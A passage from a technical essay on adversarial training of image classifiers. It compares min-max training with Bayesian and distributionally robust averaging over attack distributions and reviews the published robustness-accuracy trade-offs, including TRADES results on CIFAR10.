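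The difficulty disappears if the reference is a distribution $r$ over attacks on one example, spread over the whole ball. Let the attacker choose any distribution $q$ of attacks, at a price of $1/\gamma$ per unit of divergence from $r$. Write $\pi$ for the Gibbs attack distribution, with density $r\,e^{\gamma L}/\mathbb{E}_r[e^{\gamma L}]$. Taking the logarithm of $q/\pi$ and averaging over $q$ gives

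$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]+\log\mathbb{E}_r[e^{\gamma L}],$$

which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\frac1\gamma\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)=\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_r[e^{\gamma L}]-\frac1\gamma\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The attacker maximises the left-hand side. On the right, only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero when $q=\pi$ and negative otherwise, so the attacker's best choice is the Gibbs distribution $\pi$, and the maximum value is the entropic objective.

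This holds for the three attacks with losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3. At $\gamma=1$, the Gibbs average is 1.868 and the divergence of the Gibbs distribution from $r$ is 0.395. Subtracting the divergence from the average gives 1.473, the entropic objective.

If the attacker instead has a limit $\kappa$ on the divergence, he again chooses a Gibbs distribution, with $\gamma$ just high enough for the divergence to reach $\kappa$. His objective has no penalty term, so the worst-case value is the Gibbs average itself, which is 1.87 at $\kappa=0.395$. The Gibbs average is thus the value of a DRO problem that limits the divergence, and the entropic objective is the value of one that penalises it.

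Ding and colleagues minimise the Gibbs average with $\gamma$ fixed, which is a third problem. If the limit $\kappa$ is fixed instead, $\gamma$ changes with the network and from one example to the next, and the covariance term in their gradient disappears, as it does for Yinpeng Dong's group.

### From one prior to every distribution

These sets form a scale. At one end is a Bayesian defender with a single attack distribution, and at the other is a defender who allows for every distribution on the ball. In the three-attack example, the scale looks like this:

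| Attack distributions in the set | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only r | 1.03 |
| Within a divergence of 0.01 from r | 1.17 |
| Within a divergence of 0.395 from r | 1.87 |
| All distributions over the three attacks | 2.30 |

Adding distributions to a set never lowers the highest expected loss. But a set containing only a point mass on the worst attack also produces the last row, so we can't tell from the objective alone how many distributions the defender considered.

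With three equally likely attacks, a limit of $\log 3\approx1.10$ admits every distribution. The limit must be far higher for images, because any distribution confined to the tiny region of worst attacks in the earlier CIFAR10 calculation has a divergence of at least 2,129. A point mass has an infinite divergence from uniform noise, so no finite $\kappa$ admits it.

Between the two ends, a defender can learn about the attacker from past attacks and still allow for errors in her model. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed a method for this in stochastic optimisation generally, without attackers in mind. They start from a family of distributions $p_\eta$ with an unknown parameter $\eta$ and use data to compute a posterior for it. For each $\eta$ they find the worst distribution near $p_\eta$, then average these worst cases over the posterior.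 Applied to attacks, with $\eta$ describing the type of attacker, the objective for one example is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\mid\text{data}}\Big[\sup_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\eta)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[L]\Big].$$

At $\kappa=0$ this is the ordinary Bayesian average. If the set is the same for every $\eta$, the posterior has no effect and the problem is ordinary DRO. For small $\kappa$, each worst case is roughly the mean loss under $p_\eta$ plus $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ times its standard deviation. Shapiro and colleagues also prove that, when no member of the family is correct, the posterior concentrates on the member with the lowest divergence from the truth. The worst-case step is meant to cover the remaining error, which more data cannot remove.

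Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, use the posterior to build a single set of distributions and take one worst case over it. They report better results on new data than earlier Bayesian DRO in the newsvendor problem, a version of Scarf's stock-ordering question. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) defines two such sets. The first contains distributions close to the posterior average of the $p_\eta$, and the second those with a small posterior average divergence from $p_\eta$. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) instead uses the smallest ball of parameter values that has a chosen posterior probability.

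An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The defender thinks her attacker is equally likely to be careless or skilled. A careless attacker chooses the three attacks with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a skilled one with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The divergence limit is 0.3.

| How the defender uses the posterior | Objective |
|---|---|
| Average over the two types | 1.05 |
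| Worst distribution with a low average divergence from the types | 1.34 |
| Worst of the two types | 1.60 |
| Average of the worst cases around each type | 1.65 |
| Worst case around the average of the types | 1.79 |
| Worst of all distributions | 2.30 |

The same beliefs and the same limit give values from 1.34 to 1.79, depending on where the defender takes the average. Part of this ordering holds in general because KL divergence is convex. The worst case around the average distribution is never lower than the average of the worst cases, or than the worst case among distributions whose average divergence is within the limit. There can also be no distributions whose average divergence is within the limit. Here every distribution has an average divergence of at least 0.236 from the two types, so none would meet a limit of 0.2.

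### Guarantees from a finite sample

A developer trains on a sample but wants protection for the population. Many statistical results on DRO shrink the ambiguity set as data accumulate, which makes sense if the set represents uncertainty about the data distribution. An attacker's reach does not shrink when the defender collects more images. Birrell and Shen therefore keep the size of the set fixed. They prove that, for a loss between 0 and $\beta$ that cannot change too quickly with the input, the lowest worst-case loss on the sample differs from that of the population by more than $2D_n+s$ in a given direction with probability at most

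$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2n}{\beta^2}\right).$$

If the loss cannot exceed 10 and there are 50,000 training images, $s=0.055$ gives a probability of 5%. For neural networks the harder part is $D_n$, which measures how flexible the set of networks is and may be much larger. The theorem also compares exact optima, whereas PGD and gradient descent find approximate ones.

Their result covers soft balls like those of Bui and colleagues, which earlier guarantees did not. It also extends to sets that combine transport with divergence. In the KL version, the attacker first moves each input and then gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses after the attack. These weights have the Gibbs form, but they apply to examples in the data set, not to different attacks on one example.

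Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two central limit theorems for sample estimates of the lowest achievable adversarial risk. The theorems describe the random error in the estimate, so a researcher can in principle put error bars on it. One theorem centres the error on the expected value of the estimate, while the other centres it on the population value, but only after smoothing. For two-class problems, the paper also proves that the best robust classifier is unique under suitable conditions.

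Kim and Kwon let the defender choose any function from inputs to label probabilities, and the loss is one minus the probability it assigns to the true label. Their theorems therefore describe the best that any classifier could do against the attacker. A neural network trained with cross-entropy may do much worse.

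## Does the worst case express certainty about the attacker or ignorance?

Arce and colleagues criticise adversarial training for leaving out the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. A supporter of the method can answer that a defender who prepares for the worst attack in the ball doesn't claim to know which attack will come. The objective is the same whether the defender is certain that the worst attack will come or declines to guess, because the highest loss in the ball is also the highest expected loss over all distributions on it. The two kinds of defender differ only in their other choices.

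### A bet on an unknown urn

Economists have a theory of people who decline to guess the odds. It grew out of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A bet on a colour wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) point out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that no probability fits these preferences. Black and red would each need a probability below one half in urn B, but the two must add up to one.

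Their explanation is that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they keep a set $C$ of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the probability of black could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, either bet on urn B is worth $30, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. In ordinary expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good in every state of the world. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a coin to pick a colour for urn B has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn holds, so the mixture is worth $50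 although each bet alone is worth $30. With a few standard axioms, these conditions hold exactly when a person maximises the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set $C$. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. The version published in 1989 contains the same theorem.

Adversarial training follows this rule if utility is minus the loss and $C$ contains every distribution on the ball. In 1950, Abraham Wald recommended minimax decisions for problems where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

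### Certain of the attacker, ignorant of the attack

The uniqueness of $C$ seems to support the ignorance reading, but the answer depends on what one treats as unknown. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the state of the world does not react to the decision. If the state is the changed input $x'$, then in general only the full set of distributions ranks networks by their worst loss. If the state is the attacker's rule for turning a network into an attack, a single belief that puts probability one on the rule "choose the best response" gives the same ranking of all networks.

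A side bet would distinguish certainty from ignorance. Suppose the three attacks have losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, and the defender is offered a bet that pays $100 if the attacker uses the worst one. The attacker doesn't know about the bet. A defender who is certain that the attacker will use the worst attack values the bet at $100. A defender who allows for every distribution over the attacks values it at nothing, and would also put no value on a bet that pays $100 if the worst attack isn't used. Most developers would probably name a price in between, as a Bayesian with a spread-out attack distribution would.

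Under both readings, adversarial training makes no use of information about past attackers. A defender who is certain about the attacker gives probability one to the best response, so past attacks can't change that belief. An ignorant defender allows for every distribution over sequences of attacks, and whatever the past attacks were, some of those distributions make the worst attack certain to come next.

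### The prior that makes the worst case optimal

Statisticians also connect a worst case to a belief through the least favourable prior. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, imagines an adversary who picks the prior and a statistician who picks the best procedure for it. A prior is least favourable if the lowest expected loss the statistician can achieve under it is higher than under any other prior.

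Suppose a rule is optimal under a prior $\pi$, and its expected loss under $\pi$ equals its highest loss across all states. Then the rule is minimax and $\pi$ is least favourable. The rule is minimax because any other rule's highest loss is at least that other rule's expected loss under $\pi$. This is at least the optimal rule's expected loss under $\pi$, which equals the optimal rule's highest loss.

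In the toy problem with loss $(z-\theta)^2$ and attacks $z$ between −1 and 1, the min-max choice was $\theta=0$, with a loss of 1. If the defender believes the attacker chooses between $z=1$ and $z=-1` by a fair coin toss, whatever $\theta$ she picks, her best $\theta$ is the mean, 0, and her expected loss is 1, so the coin toss is least favourable. Other beliefs lead to the same choice. A defender who is sure of $z=0$ also picks $\theta=0$ but expects no loss, and one with a uniform prior expects a loss of 1/3. Hoff's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Only the coin toss gives both the min-max choice and the loss of 1, and a defender who believes in it is considerably uncertain about the attack.

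The least favourable prior is seldom anyone's actual belief, though. Hoff's main example is estimating a probability of success from $n$ trials under squared error. The minimax estimate is the Bayes estimate under a beta$(\sqrt n/2,\sqrt n/2)$ prior, which is beta(5, 5) for 100 trials and beta(50, 50) for 10,000. But a belief about the probability should not depend on how many trials someone plans to run. The prior concentrates near one half because probabilities there are hardest to estimate. With 100 trials, the minimax estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the observed success rate only if the true probability is between 0.29 and 0.71.

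A minimax rule is also a Bayes rule whenever a least favourable prior exists and the order of play makes no difference to the expected loss. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004), Grünwald and Dawid prove results of this kind for convex sets of distributions under various regularity conditions. They call the minimax act "robust Bayes", but warn that minimax approaches have problems of their own. Their theory also assumes that nature does not respond to what the decision-maker does, whereas an attacker who has seen the network does.

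### Who moves last

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that an attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed classifier. A point mass on the best response therefore correctly describes an attacker who sees the finished network and optimises against it.

Meunier and colleagues show that an attacker who must instead choose before seeing the classifier should randomise. Rios Insua and colleagues treat white-box attacks as games in which the defender moves first, and black-box attacks as games in which both sides move at once. They consider "gray box" attacks, where the attacker knows only part of the system, the most common in security. When both sides move at once, the defender's forecast depends on what the attacker expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. They stop this regress at the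 level where the defender has no more information and suggest a non-informative distribution there, which brings ignorance back into the Bayesian model at that level.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a two-class game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input he moves or for how far he moves it. They prove that no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best replies to each other. The penalised attacker moves only inputs that he can push across the decision boundary. This leaves a strip on one side of the boundary with no inputs from the class assigned to it, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip, and then the attack no longer works. Moving second therefore gives the attacker a strict advantage. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist.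 With two bell-shaped classes on a line, for example, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, and the old boundary remains the best one.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never achieve a perfect defence, because retraining against one attack always leaves the classifier open to another. This is a fair warning to a developer who keeps retraining against the latest attack, but it is not an objection to the min-max classifier, which a defender chooses because she expects the attacker to respond to her choice.

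### Randomising the classifier

The defender can also randomise by drawing a classifier for each input. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in their penalised game. The second classifier in the mixture is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. With suitable weights, an attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds too rarely to justify the penalty, and an attack on the first now fails some of the time.

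Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both sides randomise. For a bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, they prove that the game has the same value whichever side moves first. A worst attack distribution always exists, and it is a least favourable prior in Hoff's sense. Approximate equilibria also always exist, and exact ones exist if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different game. A randomised min-max classifier, if one exists, is therefore a Bayes rule.

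In the motivating example, negative inputs are at 0, positive inputs are at −1 and 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Each errs on a quarter of clean inputs and on every attacked input, but choosing between them by coin toss reduces the error under attack to three quarters on average. The coin toss helps only if the defender must use these two classifiers, because a classifier that always answers "negative" errs on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

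This is a general pattern in two-class problems with a fixed ball and a loss that counts mistakes. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers "positive". For a negative input, its worst error probability is

$$\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} s(x')=\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} s(x')>t\Big\}\,dt,$$

and the same step works for positive inputs. The right-hand side averages the worst-case errors of deterministic classifiers that answer "positive" when $s(x)>t$, so at least one of them does as well as the randomised classifier. In the example, half the thresholds give the constant classifier, with an error of 1/2, and half give one with an error of 1, which average to 3/4. Randomising can still help if attacks cost something, if there are more than two labels, or if the defender cannot train the deterministic classifier she needs.

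In experiments on CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues classified images with one of two networks chosen at random. They used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and, with probability 0.2, a second network trained on attacks against the first. They report 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. If the first network is as robust as the baseline, an attacker who targeted only that network would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%, even if the second network never erred. The reported accuracy is higher than this, so their version of PGD must have missed better attacks. Meunier and colleagues, using mixtures of up to four networks and a stronger attack, gained a little over one point. Training two networks took them about four times as long as training one, and they caution against firm conclusions.

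The defender also has to keep the draw secret and limit the attacker's retries. An attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in five independent attempts with probability 0.97.

### The ball is a belief too

A defender who allows for every distribution on the norm ball may know nothing about which attack the attacker will choose, but she is certain about his abilities, because she gives probability zero to everything outside the ball. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that norm balls represent the attacks people carry out, and cite a printed sticker that fools image classifiers. Kim and Kwon list altered stop signs, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear.

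Two balls with similar volumes can contain very different attacks. For CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues treat an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 0.03 and a Euclidean radius of 0.8 as comparable because the balls have roughly equal volumes. An attack that moves all 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 has a Euclidean length of 1.7, about twice the Euclidean radius. Changing one pixel value by 0.8 stays inside the Euclidean ball but is about 27 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

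To illustrate the effect on training with an invented example, suppose the loss is linear in the input. Network P relies on one pixel value, with a gradient of 10, while network S uses every pixel value, with a gradient of 0.08 for each. The table gives the increase in loss under the worst attack of each type.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.03 | Euclidean attack, radius 0.8 | Average | Maximum |
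|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 8.00 | 4.15 | 8.00 |
| S | 7.37 | 3.55 | 5.46 | 7.37 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favours P, which is the worse network if the attacker uses Euclidean ones. A defender who weights the two types equally also picks P, while one who judges each network by the type it handles worse picks S. A defender who weights the types by their probability should pick S if she thinks Euclidean attacks have a probability above 0.61.

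In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh compared training neural networks on the most damaging type of attack for each example with training them on the average over types. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type can reduce robustness to another. Their networks trained on several types were less robust to each type than networks trained on that type alone. Both strategies use the worst attack within each type, so averaging combines a prior over types with certainty about what the attacker does after choosing one.

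More recent work separates the attacks used in training from those used to judge the result. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) study support vector regression, which predicts a band of values for each input. They train the band on a finite list of changes to each example, then calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that some attack in a larger set, chosen by the user, puts a data point outside the band. The bounds need no test data and hold even if training ignored attackers. A defender could compute them for several types and strengths of attack before deciding how likely each one is.

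The method covers support vector methods and related optimisation problems, but not deep networks, which the experiments in *SHERLOC* don't cover either. Kim and Kwon's 2026 theory takes the attacker's cost function as given. Developers of deep networks still choose attack types mostly by judgement.

### When the prior is wrong

A Bayesian defender can also be confidently mistaken. In the toy problem, suppose she believes that the attack will be $z=1$ with probability 0.9 and $z=-1$ with probability 0.1, whatever $\theta$ she chooses. She then sets $\theta=0.8$. The table compares her with a min-max defender and a second Bayesian defender. The second Bayesian assigns 20% probability to an attacker who sees $\theta$ and responds optimally, and 80% to the attacker the first Bayesian expects.

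| Defender | θ | Loss if attacks split 90/10 | Loss if attacks split 50/50 | Loss if the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a fixed 90/10 split | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 3.24 |
| Allows a 20% chance of a response | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 2.07 |
| Min-max | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first defender loses much less by getting the split wrong than by overlooking the attacker's ability to respond. Forecasting the attack conditional on $\theta$, as adversarial risk analysis does, guards against the larger error. If $q$ is the probability of a responsive attacker, the best choice is $\theta=0.8-1.8q$ for $q$ up to $4/9$ and $\theta=0$ for larger $q$. A Bayesian who gives a responsive attacker a 45% chance therefore makes exactly the min-max choice, although she is neither certain of the worst case nor ignorant about the attacker.

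### Where the probabilities could come from

The defender must choose distributions for how often attacks occur, which type they are and how the attacker carries them out. She can estimate the frequency from records, but these are biased towards attacks she already catches. If two types are equally common and her system detects 80% of one and 20% of the other, her log will contain four times as many of the first. Training on those proportions would mainly strengthen the defence against the type it already detects better.

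For attack types, Rios Insua and colleagues suggest starting with an assessment of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In work on reinforcement learning, they also put a Dirichlet prior on several models of the opponent and add one to a model's count whenever it explains the opponent's latest action. If a defender starts with a count of one for each of three types, then sees eight attacks of the first type and two of the second, the types' probabilities become 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. This works best if attackers keep their habits. A new defence gives them a reason to change, and the old counts then no longer describe their behaviour.

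The attacker's step size is harder to infer from records. The defender sees the altered input but seldom the original, and never sees the attacker's program. Different step sizes can also produce nearly the same image. The beta and Poisson distributions in the Madrid group's simulator are therefore more like training settings than beliefs that records could correct.

A defender who knows only the average of some quantity can use Grünwald and Dawid's theory to choose a full distribution over attacks. Among the distributions with that average, the one with the highest entropy has probabilities exponential in the quantity. It is also the minimax forecast when the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If the quantity is the loss, this is a Gibbs attack distribution. For the three attacks, a recorded average loss of 1.87 gives $\gamma=1$. The defender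 could therefore set $\gamma$ from records, although the average applies only to the network that the attackers faced.

The same logarithmic penalty can test a forecast of attack types against later attacks. A defender who was certain of one type receives an infinite penalty the first time another appears. Where there are no records of real attacks, a developer could hire people to attack the system and note which methods they try first and when they give up. Their choices would show what skilled people can do, but not which attacks a spammer would find profitable.

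## Does averaging over attacks cost less accuracy on unattacked inputs?

The practical argument for averaging over a distribution of attacks is that it should reduce clean accuracy less than min-max training, which gives up accuracy to stop attacks that may never come. Robey and colleagues argue this way when they call adversarial training overly conservative. The comparison is useful if it holds robustness fixed, so that of two networks that resist the same attack equally well, the one trained on a distribution of attacks should be more accurate on clean inputs. Otherwise, a network trained on harmless noise would support the argument, because it keeps nearly all its clean accuracy, even though it gains almost no protection.

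### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first feature of the input equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

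With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training relies on it. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of this average to $-0.03y$, which reduces the accuracy of its sign to 0.1%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, which would have to move by more than 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces this classifier.

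They also prove a limit for every classifier. Let $a$ be the error rate when all the evidence points to the true label, and $b$ the error rate when the first feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. The clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$. After the attack, the weak features look as if they came from the other label. An input whose first feature is right then looks exactly like a clean input of the other label whose first feature is wrong, so the classifier gets it right with probability $b$. Accuracy under attack is therefore $pb+(1-p)a$. If the clean error is at most $\delta$, this can't exceed

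$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

A Bayesian defender can use the same two formulas to choose $b$. If the attacker changes a share $\pi$ of the inputs, expected accuracy is $1-\pi$ times clean accuracy plus $\pi$ times accuracy under attack. The coefficient of $b$ in this sum is $\pi-(1-p)$. When $\pi$ is below 5%, the defender wants $b$ as low as possible and trusts the weak features. When $\pi$ is above 5%, she wants $b=1$, which means following the first feature even when all the others disagree. This is the min-max classifier, with 95% clean accuracy. In this example, averaging preserves clean accuracy only if the defender thinks attacks are rare, in which case nearly every attack will succeed.

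### Mistakes near the boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The first part, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the error rate on clean inputs. The second is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The identity holds for any classifier, so it doesn't by itself prove that the two parts conflict, but an example shows that they can. In this example, the line from 0 to 1 is divided into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels makes no clean errors but fails on every attacked input, while one that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

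TRADES, the training method that came out of this analysis, uses the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the boundary part. Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty in experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, using $\varepsilon=0.031$ (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight on the penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 |
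| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

The first increase in the weight raises robustness by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points, while the last raises robustness by 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with a ball of radius 0.1, clean accuracy falls only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range of weights.

TRADES searches for the most damaging perturbation, just as ordinary adversarial training does. So a defender who thinks min-max training loses too much clean accuracy can recover some by lowering the weight on TRADES's robustness term, without a distribution over attacks. Any method that averages over attacks has to achieve a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than the results in this table.

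### Are photographs like these examples?

Both examples depend on inputs with different labels being close together or hard to tell apart. Suppose instead that any two inputs with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class then makes no mistakes, even under attack, because an attacked input is at most $\varepsilon$ from its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues from this kind of separation that the conflict is not inherent in image data, which would mean that training methods cause it.

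The argument is right that a classifier can be accurate and robust on the collected images, but separation among those images is weak evidence about the population they came from. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two independent draws nearly always differ by several units in at least one feature, far more than the 0.12 required, yet no classifier can be accurate and robust on the whole distribution. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image may also do badly on new images.

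*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that the training set is too small. An invented regression problem shows how correct extra data can make a model worse. It has three independent features with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 10, and the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$. The only training example is $(1,0,0)$ with $y=1$. Many rules fit it, and the one with the smallest weights is $y=x_1$, whose mean squared error on new inputs is 1. A perturbed copy, $(2,-1,1)$, is then added with the same label, which is correct because the true rule gives 1 for both. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$, and the error rises to 2.75 because the model now puts weight on the third feature, which varies most.

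The remedy in that paper is robust self-training. The developer trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and trains a robust network on the original training set and the newly labelled inputs. One version applies the TRADES penalty to both sets. The equivalent in the regression problem is to choose the rule that agrees most closely with the ordinary model on typical inputs, among the rules that fit both examples. That rule has weights $(1,\,0.91,\,-0.09)$ and an error of 0.09, lower than either of the others.

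Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unattacked inputs when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than those trained normally. If more data would eventually close this gap, the standard datasets are too small to show it.

Much larger training sets seem to help. In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues' largest CIFAR10 network scored 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under PGD, while the same architecture scored 95.3% on clean images with ordinary training. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% clean and 74% under AutoAttack, a harder test, with a bigger network and generated images, as reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predicted that robustness would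 level off near 90%. On ImageNet, with half the attack radius, Chang Liu and colleagues reported about 79% clean and 60% under attack in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). On CIFAR10, scaling up worst-case training has recovered more clean accuracy than any averaging method has at a useful level of robustness.

### Three changes that look like one

Experiments on attack distributions usually include clean examples in the training batch, train on weaker attacks, and make the attack uncertain, all at the same time. Only the last of these changes is specific to averaging over attacks.

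Tsipras and colleagues tested the first change on its own. They trained some CIFAR10 networks on PGD attacks alone and others on equal parts of clean and attacked images, then tested each network against attacks of the same radius as in its training. With ordinary training, accuracy on clean images was 92.2%.

| Radius | Clean, all attacked (%) | Clean, half attacked (%) | Robust, all attacked (%) | Robust, half attacked (%) |
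|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 84.7 | 41.9 | 37.6 |

At the largest radius, the clean images restore 5 points of clean accuracy and reduce robustness by 4 points. The attack method is known here, so the only uncertainty is whether an attack happens. Arce and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST, where their channels kept high clean accuracy only when the training data included clean images.

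Training on weaker attacks has almost the same effect on clean accuracy as mixing in clean examples. Suppose the loss rises in proportion to the size of an attack, and the worst attack at radius $\varepsilon$ raises it by $M$. If half the inputs are attacked, the average loss rises by $M/2$, the same increase as under min-max training at radius $\varepsilon/2$. The results in the table are roughly consistent with this. Training on half-attacked batches at 8/255 gives 84.7% clean accuracy, and training on fully attacked batches at 4/255 gives 86.5%. Half-attacked batches at 4/255 give 88.3%, and fully attacked batches at 2/255 give 89.6%. The half-attacked networks are a little less accurate, as expected if the loss curves upwards, because a full-size attack then raises the loss more than twice as much as a half-size one.

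The calculation also covers a defender who is unsure how far the attacker will go. If the attacker moves the input a random fraction of the way to the worst point, and that fraction averages 0.6, the defender's expected loss is approximately the min-max loss at radius $0.6\varepsilon$. To this approximation, the defender could use min-max training at that smaller radius instead of averaging over attacks.

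Measuring the third change requires varying only the spread of the attacks while keeping the share of clean images and the average damage fixed. Arce and colleagues come close when they add Gaussian noise to the attacks in their adversarial training baseline. The improvement is large, but the baseline is so weak that we can learn little about uncertainty from it.

The better evidence comes from Yinpeng Dong's group. Their learned attack distributions did about as much damage as PGD, and training on them made networks slightly more robust without reducing clean accuracy. Spreading attacks out while keeping them strong therefore seems to help a little. This differs from the benefit in the original claim, which was supposed to come from giving the worst attacks less weight.

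### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

The TRADES results give a rough baseline for other ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10. For each network below, the last column gives the clean accuracy of TRADES at that network's accuracy under PGD, interpolated between the settings that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested. DALE, a method in Robey and colleagues' comparison, draws attacks with Langevin steps and adjusts the weight on the clean loss during training.

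| Network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | TRADES at equal robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram, mini-batch | 65.4 | 11.2 | at least 91 |
| FGSM, same experiment | 55.6 | 43.7 | 87.4 |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.4 | 32.5 | 90.4 |
| PGD, same experiment | 82.0 | 45.8 | 86.4 |
| DALE | 84.8 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| PGD, same experiment | 84.4 | 47.1 | 85.8 |

The groups trained their networks differently, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the baselines help show how favourable each set-up was. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Probabilistic Adversarial Training, PGD training falls 4 points short of the yardstick, which suggests a less favourable set-up, and their own method falls 8 points short. Clean logit pairing, one of the two logit-pairing methods they tested, is a fairer comparison from the same table. It has higher accuracy than their method, both on clean inputs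 and under PGD, for both networks on both data sets.

Ding and colleagues' comparison is harder to use because both of their networks score far below the yardstick. Their CIFAR10 table also lists the FGSM network's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack as 62.6%. This is probably a copying error, because it is higher than the network's clean accuracy and identical to the figure in their MNIST table.

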